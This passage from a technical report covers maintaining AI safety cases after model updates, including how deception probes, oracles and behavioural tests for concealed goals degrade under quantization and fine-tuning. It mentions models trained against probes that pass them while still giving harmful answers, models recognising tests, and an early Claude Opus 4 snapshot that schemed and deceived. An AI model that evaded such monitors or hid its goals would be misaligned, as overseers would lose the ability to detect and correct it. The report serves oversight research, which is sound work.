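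Planted concepts are still only a substitute for the goals a developer worries about, and narrow fine-tuning may make them easier to find. How easily they are found also depends on how they are planted. Sheshadri and colleagues tested an agent on groups of models with the same 14 behaviours. Averaged over all the tools, it found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group and 22.2% in the hardest. Nobody knows which group a real concealed goal would most resemble, so the developer should plant concepts in several ways and report the results for each separately.

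The test can also miss the blind spot caused by retraining. If the developer trained O2 on B, any concealed goal in B was present throughout that training, but the 40 planted concepts were not. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment, the oracle trained with the words already in the model found 35% of them, while the oracle trained without them found 71%. O2 could therefore find 28 of the 40 planted concepts and still overlook the one goal B actually has. To test for this, the developer would have to plant a concept in a copy of B, train a new oracle on that copy, and ask it about the concept. Bersia and Gaintseva trained each oracle in about 18 hours on a single GPU, so a developer could repeat this for several concepts on a small model.

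## Tracing a change through a safety case

After checking its tools on both checkpoints, the developer will know that some of its findings about A no longer hold for B. It still has to work out which claims in the safety case depended on those findings. Safety engineers call this change impact analysis, and it is hard to do from a long written document because one bad test result can undermine a claim a hundred pages away.

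By the 1990s British standards required operators to keep their safety cases up to date, but gave little advice on how. The railway regulations of 1994 told operators to revise a case "whenever it is appropriate". Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, drew on published work and on conversations with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, which funded the research. They found that engineers had trouble noticing when a harmless-looking change mattered, lost track of knock-on effects, and often had no record of the assumptions behind a claim. They proposed drawing the argument as a diagram and tracing each change through its links.

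### The Goal Structuring Notation

The diagrams use the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. A working group of the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) produced the third version of the notation's definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

In GSN, a goal is a claim, and a solution is a reference to evidence. A strategy explains how smaller claims together support a larger one. A context sets the scope of a claim, an assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification gives the reason for a choice. Arrows with solid heads run from each claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

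A GSN diagram records what its author asserts and does not make the argument sound. The developer's argument about concealed goals might contain these elements:

| Name | Element | Content | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Goal | The assistant pursues no concealed goals | (top of the diagram) |
| Scope | Context | The assistant is checkpoint A | Main claim |
| Approach | Strategy | Argue from the model's internals and its behaviour | Main claim |
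| Probe claim | Goal | The probe raises no more alarms in tests than false alarms would explain | Approach |
| Probe result | Solution | Counts of alarms in test conversations and in harmless ones | Probe claim |
| Oracle claim | Goal | The oracle detects no concealed goal | Approach |
| Oracle result | Solution | O1's answers on 200 audit prompts | Oracle claim |
| Behaviour claim | Goal | The assistant does nothing forbidden when it seems to be unobserved | Approach |
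| Behaviour result | Solution | Records of the staged tests | Behaviour claim |

### Kelly and McDermid's method

The method has a damage phase, in which engineers find out what a change has undermined, and a recovery phase, in which they repair it. It takes five steps:

1. Recognise that something has changed that could challenge the safety case.
2. Express the challenge in the notation, by marking the context, evidence or requirement that it affects.
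3. Trace the impact along the arrows.
4. Choose a recovery action.
5. Repair the argument from the top down.

The first step can be difficult because a safety case may become invalid even if nobody has changed the system. Some British trains sound a warning when they pass a signal at danger. If the warning sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking. The equipment still works, but the safety case depends on drivers responding to the warning. Staff who review a probe's alarms could fall into the same habit after an update makes the alarms much more frequent.

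For the third step, Kelly and McDermid give rules for how far a challenge spreads. A change to a goal, strategy or solution challenges its links in every direction. The claim above may have lost its support, the elements below may now support the wrong thing, and the context may no longer fit. A change to a context spreads further, challenging the claim it is attached to and everything beneath that claim.

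This is because a context in GSN applies to the entire argument below it, so authors need not repeat it in every box. The oracle claim in the table does not mention checkpoint A, but it means "the oracle detects no concealed goal in checkpoint A", because the main claim above it is about A. If the scope changes to B, the oracle claim becomes a claim about B without any change in wording, but its evidence is still about A. Kelly and McDermid apply the same rule to assumptions and justifications. In the later SCSC standard, the rule still covers assumptions, but a justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

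In the fourth step, engineers ask whether they can weaken the requirement, narrow the context or find more evidence. They may also postpone the repair and combine it with later changes. Every repair is a change, so they have to trace its effects too. For example, a new design that restores support for one claim may invalidate a test that supports another.

Engineers repair a safety case by starting with the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence. If they started with the evidence, they might spend weeks repeating a test for a claim that the repaired argument no longer includes.

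### A flaw in the analysis tool

Kelly and McDermid try the method on part of a safety case for a nuclear reactor's computer-based control system, which must respond in under 5 seconds. Two pieces of evidence directly support the claim that it does. Static analysis, which works out the slowest path through a program without running it, gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests took 2.4 seconds. A separate argument covers the possibility that the program gets stuck in a loop.

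After the safety case has been accepted, someone discovers a flaw in the static analysis tool. The reactor and its software have not changed. The flaw challenges the timing results, then the claim that the analysis found the slowest path, then the figure of 2.7 seconds. It may also challenge the claim that the system responds within 5 seconds, but the test result of 2.4 seconds did not come from the faulty tool and is less than half the limit.

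The 5-second claim therefore still stands, but in a weaker form. Tests time only the paths that the testers ran, and the slowest path could be one they never triggered, which the static analysis was meant to rule out. Without that analysis, the claim depends on the gap between the slowest tested time, 2.4 seconds, and the 5-second limit. An untested path would have to take more than twice as long as any tested one to break the limit, which may be unlikely but is possible.

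The engineers could accept the weaker argument, postpone the repair or replace the static analysis with some other argument. Kelly and McDermid judge that rerunning the analysis with a corrected version of the tool is probably best, since only the tool was at fault. Tracing the effects of this repair shows that the new analysis must preserve the original's assumption that the times for individual instructions were correct.

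Suppose the new analysis gives 2.9 seconds. Working from the top, the engineers leave the 5-second claim unchanged, restate the worst case as 2.9 seconds, keep the claim that static analysis found the slowest path, and replace the old results with the new ones. If the new figure had been 5.5 seconds, the 5-second claim would have failed, and the engineers would have had to change the system or the limit.

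### Replacing A and replacing O1

The developer's update changes the scope of its main claim from A to B. Under the rule for contexts, this challenges the strategy, all three claims beneath it and all their evidence, including the findings about A's internals and the behavioural tests.

Replacing O1 affects less of the diagram. Suppose the assistant is still A, and the developer withdraws O1 after finding a fault in it. The challenge starts at the oracle result, spreads to the oracle claim and may reach the main claim, but the evidence from the probe and the behavioural tests is unaffected. As in the reactor case, the main claim could stand in a weaker form until the developer has asked O2 the 200 questions.

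The developer's claim would lose more support than the reactor's did. Kelly and McDermid use "diverse argument" for several lines of support that would each be enough alone. The reactor test alone could support the 5-second claim, at least for a time. But neither the probe nor the staged tests would be enough alone to show that the assistant has no concealed goals, and even both together may not be enough. The table does not show this. In SCSC's standard, supporting claims jointly establish the claim above them, and a diagram with three branches need not show whether two would be enough.

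The diagram can also omit a connection between branches. If the developer had too few labelled examples to train its probe and used O1 to label more, a fault in O1 could have put wrong labels into the probe's training data, and the probe result would be in doubt too. The table would not show this, because GSN links evidence to claims but not to other evidence. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge this limitation. Their example is a study of how components fail, whose results feed into a fault tree, a diagram used to calculate the chance of an accident from the chances of smaller failures. Before they start tracing, engineers have to realise that a change to the study affects the fault tree.

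Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, suggest attaching an input manifest to each piece of evidence. The manifest lists everything that went into the evidence, including the tool, with version numbers. In their example, an analysis of a fuel-monitoring system depends on version 1.5 of an analysis tool and version 1.0 of the software's architecture. When the architecture moves to version 1.1, a program can flag the analysis as out of date. If the inputs have manifests of their own, the program can also follow indirect dependencies. For the developer, the manifests might look like this:

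| Item | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Probe result | Checkpoint A, probe version 1, test conversations, harmless conversations |
| Probe version 1 | Checkpoint A, labelled answers |
| Labelled answers | Checkpoint A, O1 |
| Oracle result | Checkpoint A, O1, audit prompts |
| O1 | Checkpoint A, training questions |
| Behaviour result | Checkpoint A, staged scenarios |

A search for everything that depends on O1 returns the oracle result, the labelled answers, the probe and the probe result. A search for checkpoint A returns the whole table. The researchers had not yet built or tested such checks. A manifest can also include only the dependencies that someone has noticed. If nobody noticed that one engineer's idea of deception shaped both the probe's training examples and the audit prompts, the manifest would not include that connection.

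To repair the argument for B, the developer first decides what to claim. It could weaken the main claim to cover only the kinds of deception its tests can detect. It could narrow the scope by keeping A for work on sensitive systems and using B elsewhere. Or it could collect new evidence for the original claim. If it restricts B's permissions, the staged tests may no longer match what B can do in practice, so the developer would have to trace that effect as well. The developer can't tell whether it needs a probe that works on B until it has settled the main claim.

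### Safety margins

Kelly and McDermid also describe ways to build an argument so that a challenge does not spread far. One is a safety margin, which exists when the evidence shows more than the claim above it requires. In their example, the chance of a hazard must be below one in a million per year, and a fault tree shows that it is below one in ten million. If experience later suggests that the chance is three in ten million, the engineers must correct the fault tree claim, but the claim above it still holds.

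The developer could leave a margin in its claim about the probe. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the probe caught 75% of deceptive conversations, because their average score was 0.67 standard deviations above the threshold. If an update lowers every score by d standard deviations, the share the probe catches is

Φ(0.67 − d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A drop of 0.67 reduces the share to 50%. If the safety case requires the probe to catch only half of deceptive conversations, the claim survives any drop smaller than 0.67. If the safety case requires 70%, a drop of 0.15 is enough to break the claim.

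The developer still has to measure the shift on B to know whether it is within the margin. In this example, the developer could measure it on harmless conversations because every score moves by the same amount, but a real update may shift the scores of deceptive conversations differently. The shift may also be larger than any margin the developer would have thought to leave, as with the update described earlier that raised a false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%.

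A claim that something is absent has no obvious margin, but the developer can create one by stating the claim as a probability. With the invented figures from the last section, the chance of a concealed goal was 1.1% after O1 found nothing in A. If O1 found nothing in B, where it was much less sensitive, the chance would be 4.8%. The updated model would barely meet a requirement of less than 5%. Both figures depend on the guess that the chance was 10% before any audit, so a margin this small would not justify much confidence.

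### Why similar evidence fails together

Another way to contain a challenge is to use diverse evidence, so that one fault cannot undermine all the support for a claim. Kelly and McDermid give the example of using both formal analysis and extensive rig tests to show that a hazard is impossible or absent. They warn that diversity offers less protection if the different kinds of evidence can fail for the same reason.

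The developer's probe and oracle both read A's activations, so one update could disable both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tool normally misses 20% of concealed goals and that their misses are independent. Together they miss only 4%. Now suppose the update has a 30% chance of rearranging the activations so badly that each tool misses 80%.

Averaged over both possibilities, each tool misses 38% of concealed goals. A developer who treated the tools as independent would multiply 0.38 by 0.38 and conclude that both miss 14%. The correct figure is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64, or 22%. Most of that comes from the bad case, in which both tools miss 64% of concealed goals.

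Moving the probe to another layer would not help much if the update changed every layer. Behavioural tests are more independent because they do not read activations. But B may recognise them as tests, and, like the probe, they depend on which kinds of misbehaviour the developer thought of. They are most useful if the developer checks that they could detect a problem the other tools would miss.

### Possible and actual impact

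The rules in Kelly and McDermid's method are deliberately pessimistic. They mark every element that a change might affect, and an engineer then judges which ones it does affect. If the engineer wrongly decides that an element is unaffected, damage to the elements beyond it can be missed, so Kelly and McDermid recommend writing the reason for each such decision on the diagram. Their software tool prompts the engineer to consider each possible effect but cannot make the decision.

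Later attempts at automation have not removed this work. *Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima) reviews 65 papers from 2000 to 2020 that describe 26 approaches. Fifteen identify only the elements that a change affects directly, without following the impact through the rest of the argument. Most also flag elements that turn out to be unaffected. Only two measure the size of the impact, and nine offer no guidance on updating the safety case afterwards.

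The most relevant gap for the developer is that the review found no approach that handles a changed contextual assumption, so an engineer has to check every argument that depends on it by hand. Replacing A with B changes such an assumption, because the whole argument is about A. The review does mention one platform that can update a component's specification when its context changes, and it cautions that it may have missed or misunderstood some tools. Its search ended in 2020, so newer tools may do better.

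In *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*, Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce unnecessary marks. Their method marks an element "revise" if its content may need rewriting, "recheck" if it may no longer be true or valid, and "reuse" otherwise. They also call evidence, such as old test results, "stale" if engineers have to produce it again.

Their example is a car's sliding door, which must not open or close under power when the car is moving faster than 15 km/h. An extra switch cuts the power above that speed in case the main controller fails to. When the designers remove the switch, the original method marks eight elements for revision and four for rechecking. The researchers assign a cost to each, counting every component name that needs revision, for a total of 48 units. If the safety case links each component name to the actual component, engineers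 can revise only the references to the missing switch, and the cost falls to 28. The costs are illustrative, and the researchers calculated a saving for only one of their six techniques.

The other techniques include a table of which changes each part of the safety case is sensitive to. For example, a claim about what happens when the door is open does not need revision if the door's software gains a new state called "stuck". A language-model developer might similarly enter "8-bit quantization does not affect the harmfulness probe". The earlier benchmark supports such an entry for the probe's AUC on two small models, but gives much weaker support to an entry about false alarms. The method is guaranteed to find every affected element only if the experts fill in the table correctly.

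Another technique applies when any one of several claims is enough to support the claim above them. If one of them is unaffected, the engineer doesn't need to recheck the upper claim. But the upper claim may have lost some of its support, as in the reactor example. Kokaly and colleagues leave changes in confidence to future work.

A reasonable compromise is to automate routine updates and leave important ones to people. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a framework that does this for autonomous systems. Designers mark claims whose evidence may need replacing and estimate the effort involved. After a change, software can help update low-impact claims, while engineers handle the high-stakes ones. Engineers would handle the claim that a model has no concealed goals. For frontier AI, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction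 for AI Systems* points to a lack of robust infrastructure and common standards for keeping evidence up to date automatically.

### Safety contracts and neural networks

Engineers can sometimes calculate in advance how large a change a safety case can tolerate. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat do this for a hypothetical aircraft braking system in *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*. The chance that the system's control unit loses the braking commands must be less than 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per flight, and a fault tree gives about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. They take one failure at a time and calculate how much more likely it could become before the total exceeded the limit.

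The most sensitive failure is a false fault report from the unit's monitor, because it can cause the loss on its own. Its probability is 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ and can rise by about 3.15 × 10⁻⁵, to roughly 40 times its original value, before breaking the limit. An electronics failure in one of the unit's two redundant channels causes the loss only if something else fails too, so it could become more than 900 times as likely before breaking the limit.

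The researchers record each result in a safety contract, which guarantees that the overall probability will stay within the limit under certain conditions. Only the named failure may become more likely, and by no more than the stated amount. It must also stay independent of other failures, and the structure of the fault tree must not change. If a change meets these conditions, engineers update the failure rate and leave the rest of the argument alone.

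Such a margin can be narrow. The contract printed in the paper mistakenly gives 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, the failure's new total probability, as the permitted increase. An increase of that size would bring the overall probability to about 3.38 × 10⁻⁵, above the limit.

The braking contract works because engineers can change one component and calculate the effect on the whole system. Training usually changes weights throughout a neural network, so the effect isn't confined to one component. There is also no formula for calculating how a change in the weights affects the chance of a concealed goal.

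Freezing some layers during retraining would partly limit where a model can change. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem that retraining a model may invalidate its safety case, because even small changes in the data can have unpredictable effects. Current practice would then require a complete new assessment. The paper proposes limiting this work by understanding which parts of the model a change could have affected. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which engineers keep large parts of a network fixed and retrain the rest.

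If the developer froze every layer up to the one its probe reads, it could keep a claim that the probe recognises deception in a fixed set of transcripts, but not the claim that the assistant rarely deceives its users. Freezing so much of the model might also stop the update from improving the assistant as much as the developer wanted.

Without such a boundary, the developer could test whether a contract's conditions hold after each update. Picardi and colleagues similarly propose turning the assumptions in a safety case into monitors. If the case assumes that a speech recogniser receives only adult voices, for example, a monitor should detect other voices. *Transfer Assurance* leaves people to decide what to do next. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) goes further by turning each piece of evidence into a numerical measure or a logical formula,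 so that a query can list the evidence a change has made invalid. Its example is an emergency braking system for a factory vehicle. *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) automates a related analysis for a pedestrian detector, but starts from a change in the detector's inputs, not its weights.

A contract for the developer's probe might compare with the braking contract like this:

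| Part | Braking system | Deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The chance of losing braking commands stays within 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per flight | The probe flags 0.5% to 2% of harmless conversations and catches at least half of deceptive ones |
| Permitted change | One failure becomes more likely by at most 3.15 × 10⁻⁵ | On stored conversations of both kinds, average scores move by at most 0.25 standard deviations and the spread stays the same |
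| Independence | The failure remains independent of the others | The developer did not train B to lower the probe's scores |
| Structure | The fault tree keeps the same logic | The probe reads the same layer, and its activations have the same width |

The probe's figures assume normally distributed scores, as in the earlier example. Raising the scores by 0.25 increases the false-alarm rate to 1.9%. Lowering them by 0.25 reduces it to 0.5%, and the probe then catches about 66% of deceptive conversations. The permitted change is therefore small enough that both commitments still hold.

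The braking contract lets an engineer assess a proposed component on paper before installing it. The probe contract can be checked only after B exists, because nobody can reliably calculate from the training data how much the scores will change. The probe contract also covers only the kinds of deception in the stored conversations.

The main claim would need a different contract, with a measurable condition under which B is guaranteed to have no concealed goal. Tests with planted goals cannot provide that guarantee, because training may have created a goal unlike any of the planted ones. Black-box tests of A cannot provide it either, given the hair-trigger theorem. The developer can therefore use a contract to preserve some of the evidence about the probe, but must examine B before making the main claim again.

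## What should trigger a new check, and how much to redo

Before the developer can examine B, someone has to decide that it needs a new check. That decision is easy when B is a named release. But a company may quantize a model one week, fine-tune it the next and replace an interpreter the week after. Staff who decide case by case under a deadline will usually find a reason to skip the check, so they need one rule for when to check again and another for how much to redo.

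### Four kinds of trigger

A rule can require a check after an event, after a certain amount of change, after a set time, or after a warning from a quick test.

| Trigger | Example | Typical miss | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Any change to the weights or the interpreter | A change nobody put on the list | A quantization that leaves every probe working |
| Amount of change | A large rise in training compute or capability | A short fine-tuning run that breaks refusals | A far more capable model whose old findings still hold |
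| Elapsed time | Every six months | An update released the day after a check | A model that has not changed |
| Warning | A jump in a probe's estimated alarm rate | Damage that the test does not measure | A shift in scores that does no harm |

Event triggers are easy to apply because developers know when they have changed the weights, but a complete list of events is harder to write. A list of weight changes would miss the default system block introduced with Llama 3.1 and the discovery of a fault in an interpreter. A complete list would also trigger checks after many changes that had no large effect. In the benchmark by Duan, a rule that covered every update would have required 840 checks after quantization to find 16 large drops, or one in about 50.

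The experiments do not support the assumption behind amount-of-change triggers, that larger changes do more damage. Guo and colleagues broke a model's refusals with 100 harmless examples, and in Shire and Kim's LoRA runs the shortest training changed the alarm rate most. Developers have still used compute as a trigger. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's early policy called for a safety buffer that would cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its log of policy changes that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. Capability triggers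 can miss updates that change a model's aims but not its abilities.

Time limits catch slow changes and changes that nobody listed. But if a developer updates its model monthly and checks it every six months, five of every six updates reach users unchecked. A tight deadline can also make the check worse. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit and found that the delay had improved them. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do).

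A quick test saves more work when updates do damage less often. Shire and Kim tried their estimated-rate check on 156 combinations of update and layer, of which about 103 were damaged. At the accuracy they report, the check would flag about 100 combinations for a full examination and miss eight damaged ones, saving only a third of the work. If 16 had been damaged, the same accuracy would mean about 29 full examinations and one or two misses.

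Quick tests also detect problems only if someone runs them. A sensible rule therefore requires them after any change to the weights, the system prompt or the interpreter, followed by a fuller examination if a result is bad. It also sets a time limit for rechecking, to catch anything missed. This rule doesn't fully work for the claim that A pursues no concealed goals, because nobody has a quick test whose clean result would justify skipping the fuller examination.

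### What the current rules require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, uses both elapsed time and the amount of change to trigger new risk analysis. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has deployed publicly as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of any newly deployed model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

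Anthropic is right to compare each new model with models it has already analysed, rather than only with its immediate predecessor, because a series of small steps could otherwise add up to a large one without ever requiring an analysis. But the trigger for public models is still based on capability. A fine-tuned version that is slightly more deceptive but no more capable than the last would not trigger an analysis, and the next Risk Report could be months away. System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, may fill part of that gap.

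Anthropic also allows itself to group similar models in one analysis if it justifies the grouping. A footnote in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests the same for the whole industry, so that developers would not need a new analysis for each release. Any such grouping relies on an argument that evidence from some models carries over to others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes such an argument openly. It claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in the models it covers. The argument also relies on how Anthropic trained the covered models and on an assessment of those models. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, in which case experience with earlier models would be a poor guide to the next one.

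Anthropic makes all these determinations itself. It must bring in an outside reviewer only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's redactions would stop readers from judging its conclusions. The trust that oversees the company can also ask for a review at other times. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls "highly capable" a very high bar.

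OpenAI relies more on events to trigger new checks. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, with new evaluations of the model and its safeguards at each stage. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's summary of its 2025 policy, adds an ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting that policy in August 2026.

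OpenAI has also changed a verdict because its evidence improved. It first judged that its model Astra might reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said that after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, it now believed Astra met the threshold. A rule that required new checks only for new model versions would not have prompted this reassessment.

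Part of this is becoming a legal matter in the European Union. The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, which companies can sign and use to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory must update its safety report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The code's examples include further post-training, access to new tools, serious incidents and advances in evaluation methods. The last would cover a developer whose new oracle contradicts its old one. If a signatory changes a model deliberately, it must update the report before releasing the new version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company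 intends to comply with the AI Act and a California law on frontier models. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight.

These rules apply to whole models and whole risk assessments, so a developer could follow all of them and still have to decide for itself whether 200 oracle answers about the last checkpoint belong in the next report.

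### Findings from earlier snapshots

Developers test models during training, so some of the evidence in a system card may come from unreleased checkpoints, called snapshots. In 2025, the outside testing group Apollo Research examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published that advice in the model's system card and said it had since dealt with a fault in the snapshot. The card covers both the final model and trends that Anthropic saw earlier in training.

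Apollo's result came from behavioural tests, but the same problem is worse for an interpretability result from a snapshot. A developer who finds a fault in a snapshot usually trains against it. The tool that found the fault is then one of the least reliable ways to confirm the fix, because the training targeted the property the tool measures. In the experiments described earlier, training for harmlessness disrupted a harmfulness probe's alarm rate, and models trained against a frozen probe passed it while still giving harmful answers.

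A clean result from a snapshot is weaker still, because later training could have introduced problems that the audit did not find. A reader can judge such a result only if the card names the snapshot, describes the training that followed and lists the tests that staff repeated on the released model. OpenAI sets a reasonable pattern by evaluating monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and again before deployment. An interpretability team could likewise run its probes and oracle on both the snapshot and the final model and report the results side by side.

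### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already faced a similar problem with medical devices. A manufacturer that significantly changed an AI device, for example by retraining software that looks for fractures in X-rays, normally needed to make a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, asks manufacturers to describe the planned modifications, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol includes the data, the retraining procedure and the performance that the new version must reach. A modification that stays within the plan and passes its tests needs no new submission, but one outside the plan may.

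The developer could write a plan of this kind for B and its successors:

| Part of the plan | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| Modifications | 8-bit quantization, and LoRA fine-tuning on the engineers' corrections |
| Protocol | Score the stored harmless and deceptive transcripts. The probe must flag 0.5% to 2% of the harmless ones and at least half of the deceptive ones |
| Impact assessment | One update could make the probe and the oracle fail together, so staff also repeat the behavioural tests |
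| Outside the plan | New reinforcement learning, a new base model, new tools or wider permissions |

Under such a plan, the developer sets its pass marks before seeing any results, when it has less reason to choose convenient ones, and an outsider agrees to them. AI developers have no equivalent of the FDA to approve these marks, though an external reviewer could do it. But the plan needs pass marks that can be measured. A fracture detector has one because doctors can establish which X-rays show fractures. The developer can set one for the probe's alarm rate but not for the absence of concealed goals, so the plan would have to require a fuller audit of that claim after every change to the weights.

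### Predicting which probes will fail

When checks take a lot of work, it helps to know where to start. Duan built a predictor that estimates how far each frozen probe's AUC will fall, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. Duan added its inputs in four groups and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes. A correlation of 1 means the predictor ranked every case correctly by AUC loss, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance.

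| Inputs, added cumulatively | Examples | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the case | Model, monitor, type of update, layer | 0.669 |
| Quality of the old probe | AUC, share of positive cases caught at a fixed false-alarm rate | 0.678 |
| Signs of fragility | Whether the update's purpose bears on what the monitor detects | 0.681 |
| Geometry of the old activations | Distance between the two classes, spread within each class, size of the probe's coefficients | 0.703 |

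Most of the predictor's accuracy comes from the description alone. Someone who knows only that a model with a privacy probe will get a LoRA update can already guess that the probe will become less reliable. Duan therefore compared the predictor with eight lookup tables, each of which predicts the average past change for similar cases, such as those with the same type of update, or the same update and layer. Duan held out part of the data, trained on the rest, and compared the best learned predictor with the best table on the held-out cases.

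| Held out of training | Best table | Best predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update of 12 | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One monitor of four | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model of two | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |
| One family of updates of six | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |

Duan had decided beforehand that success meant a gain of at least 0.05 in two of the four tests, and three reached it. The fourth, on an unseen model, fell short, and a table of published averages did nearly as well as the predictor. Any developer who trains a predictor on public models and applies it to its own is also using it on an unseen model.

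The gain on unseen updates may also be somewhat overstated. LoRA damaged almost exactly the same probes whether its correction was kept separate or merged, yet Duan counted the two versions as different updates and different families. When one was held out, the predictor had usually been trained on the other. The data contain no close counterpart to further reinforcement learning, and the predictor's accuracy there is unknown.

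Duan then ranked cells by predicted risk and measured how many large drops a developer would catch by checking only the riskiest. When 30% of the cells were checked, the predictor caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the simpler methods did. Duan does not report the share it caught. Picking cells at random would catch about 30% of the large drops on average, so if the 38 points are a lead over random picking, the predictor caught at most about 68%. A perfect ranking would have caught nearly all of them, since about 30% of all the cells had a large drop.

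Even a better predictor could only help prioritize checks. All its inputs predate the update, so two LoRA runs with the same description would receive the same prediction even if one had trained on corrupted data. It also predicts changes in AUC, so it would not flag an update that shifted only the false-alarm rate. Duan describes the predictor's role as "triage, not certification" and writes that it must not replace measurement on the updated model.

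### A budget for 20 probes

Suppose the developer runs 20 probes. At the rates in Duan's benchmark, a LoRA update would cause a large AUC drop in about nine of them (20 × 0.433 = 8.7) and leave about three below Duan's failure threshold of 0.70. Quantization would cause a large drop in fewer than one (20 × 0.019 = 0.4). If the probes failed independently, the chance of a large drop in at least one would still be 32%, so even quantization deserves a spot check.

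These numbers depend on which probes the developer has. If all 20 detected personal information, at least 16 would probably drop after fine-tuning. If all 20 were like the refusal probes, at most about two would. Probes on the same layer of the same updated model also tend to fail together, so the count could be well above or below nine. The rates come from two small models and light fine-tuning, and they leave out probes that still rank examples well but whose old threshold no longer works.

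With a 30% budget, the developer could check six of the 20 probes. If nine probes drop, as expected, the developer would miss at least three even if the predictor ranked them perfectly. Six probes picked at random would include, on average, between two and three of the nine. So after fine-tuning, the developer should check all 20 and use the predictor only to decide the order.

That is less work than it sounds. One pass of 1,000 stored harmless prompts through B yields activations at every layer, so all 20 probes can share it, and each alarm rate then takes a few seconds to compute. If a probe detects a property of the prompt, the old labels still apply and the AUC takes little extra effort. Probes that detect something the model does take much more, because somebody has to label B's own answers. Triage would save the most effort on those, but none of Duan's four monitors detects something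 the model does.

### Keep, repair, examine the difference, or re-run

Once a check is due, the developer can respond in four ways, each more expensive than the one before:

1. **Keep** the finding and write down why the update could not have affected it.
2. **Repair** the tool, by refitting the probe, realigning the activations or re-setting the threshold, and then re-validate the finding on B.
3. **Examine the difference** between A and B, for instance with model diffing, and let the old audit stand for everything the update left alone.
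4. **Re-run** the audit on B in full, as if nobody had audited A.

How much to recheck depends as much on the claim as on what changed. The table shows how much rechecking the evidence in this report seems to justify.

| Claim about A | Quantization | Light fine-tuning | More reinforcement learning | New pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones | Keep, after a spot check | Repair | Repair | Train a new probe |
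| The probe flags 1% of harmless conversations | Count again, and repair if needed | Count again, and repair if needed | Count again, and repair if needed | Set a new threshold |
| Feature 4,112 makes the model withhold information | Repeat the intervention | Repeat the intervention | Examine the difference and repeat the intervention | Re-run |
| The assistant pursues no concealed goals | Repeat the tests with planted goals | Examine the difference | Re-run | Re-run |

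The first-row entries for quantization have the most evidence behind them, and the reinforcement learning column has the least, because few of the experiments covered it. If the interpreter has also changed, the developer has to run the four-cell comparison of both interpreters on both checkpoints before any of these responses. Otherwise, they might repair a probe when the problem was in its oracle.

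Examining only the difference is attractive for the claim about concealed goals, but its errors add up over successive updates. In the invented example, the chance of a concealed goal was 1.1% after O1's clean audit of A. Suppose each fine-tuning has a 2% chance of creating one and the search for differences would miss half of those. The chance then rises to about 2.1% after one update with a clean search, and to about 6% after five such updates. The developer therefore needs to limit how many times it examines only the difference before it re-runs the whole audit. If its safety case required the chance to stay below 5%, the limit under these assumptions would be three updates.

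### The case for always re-running in full

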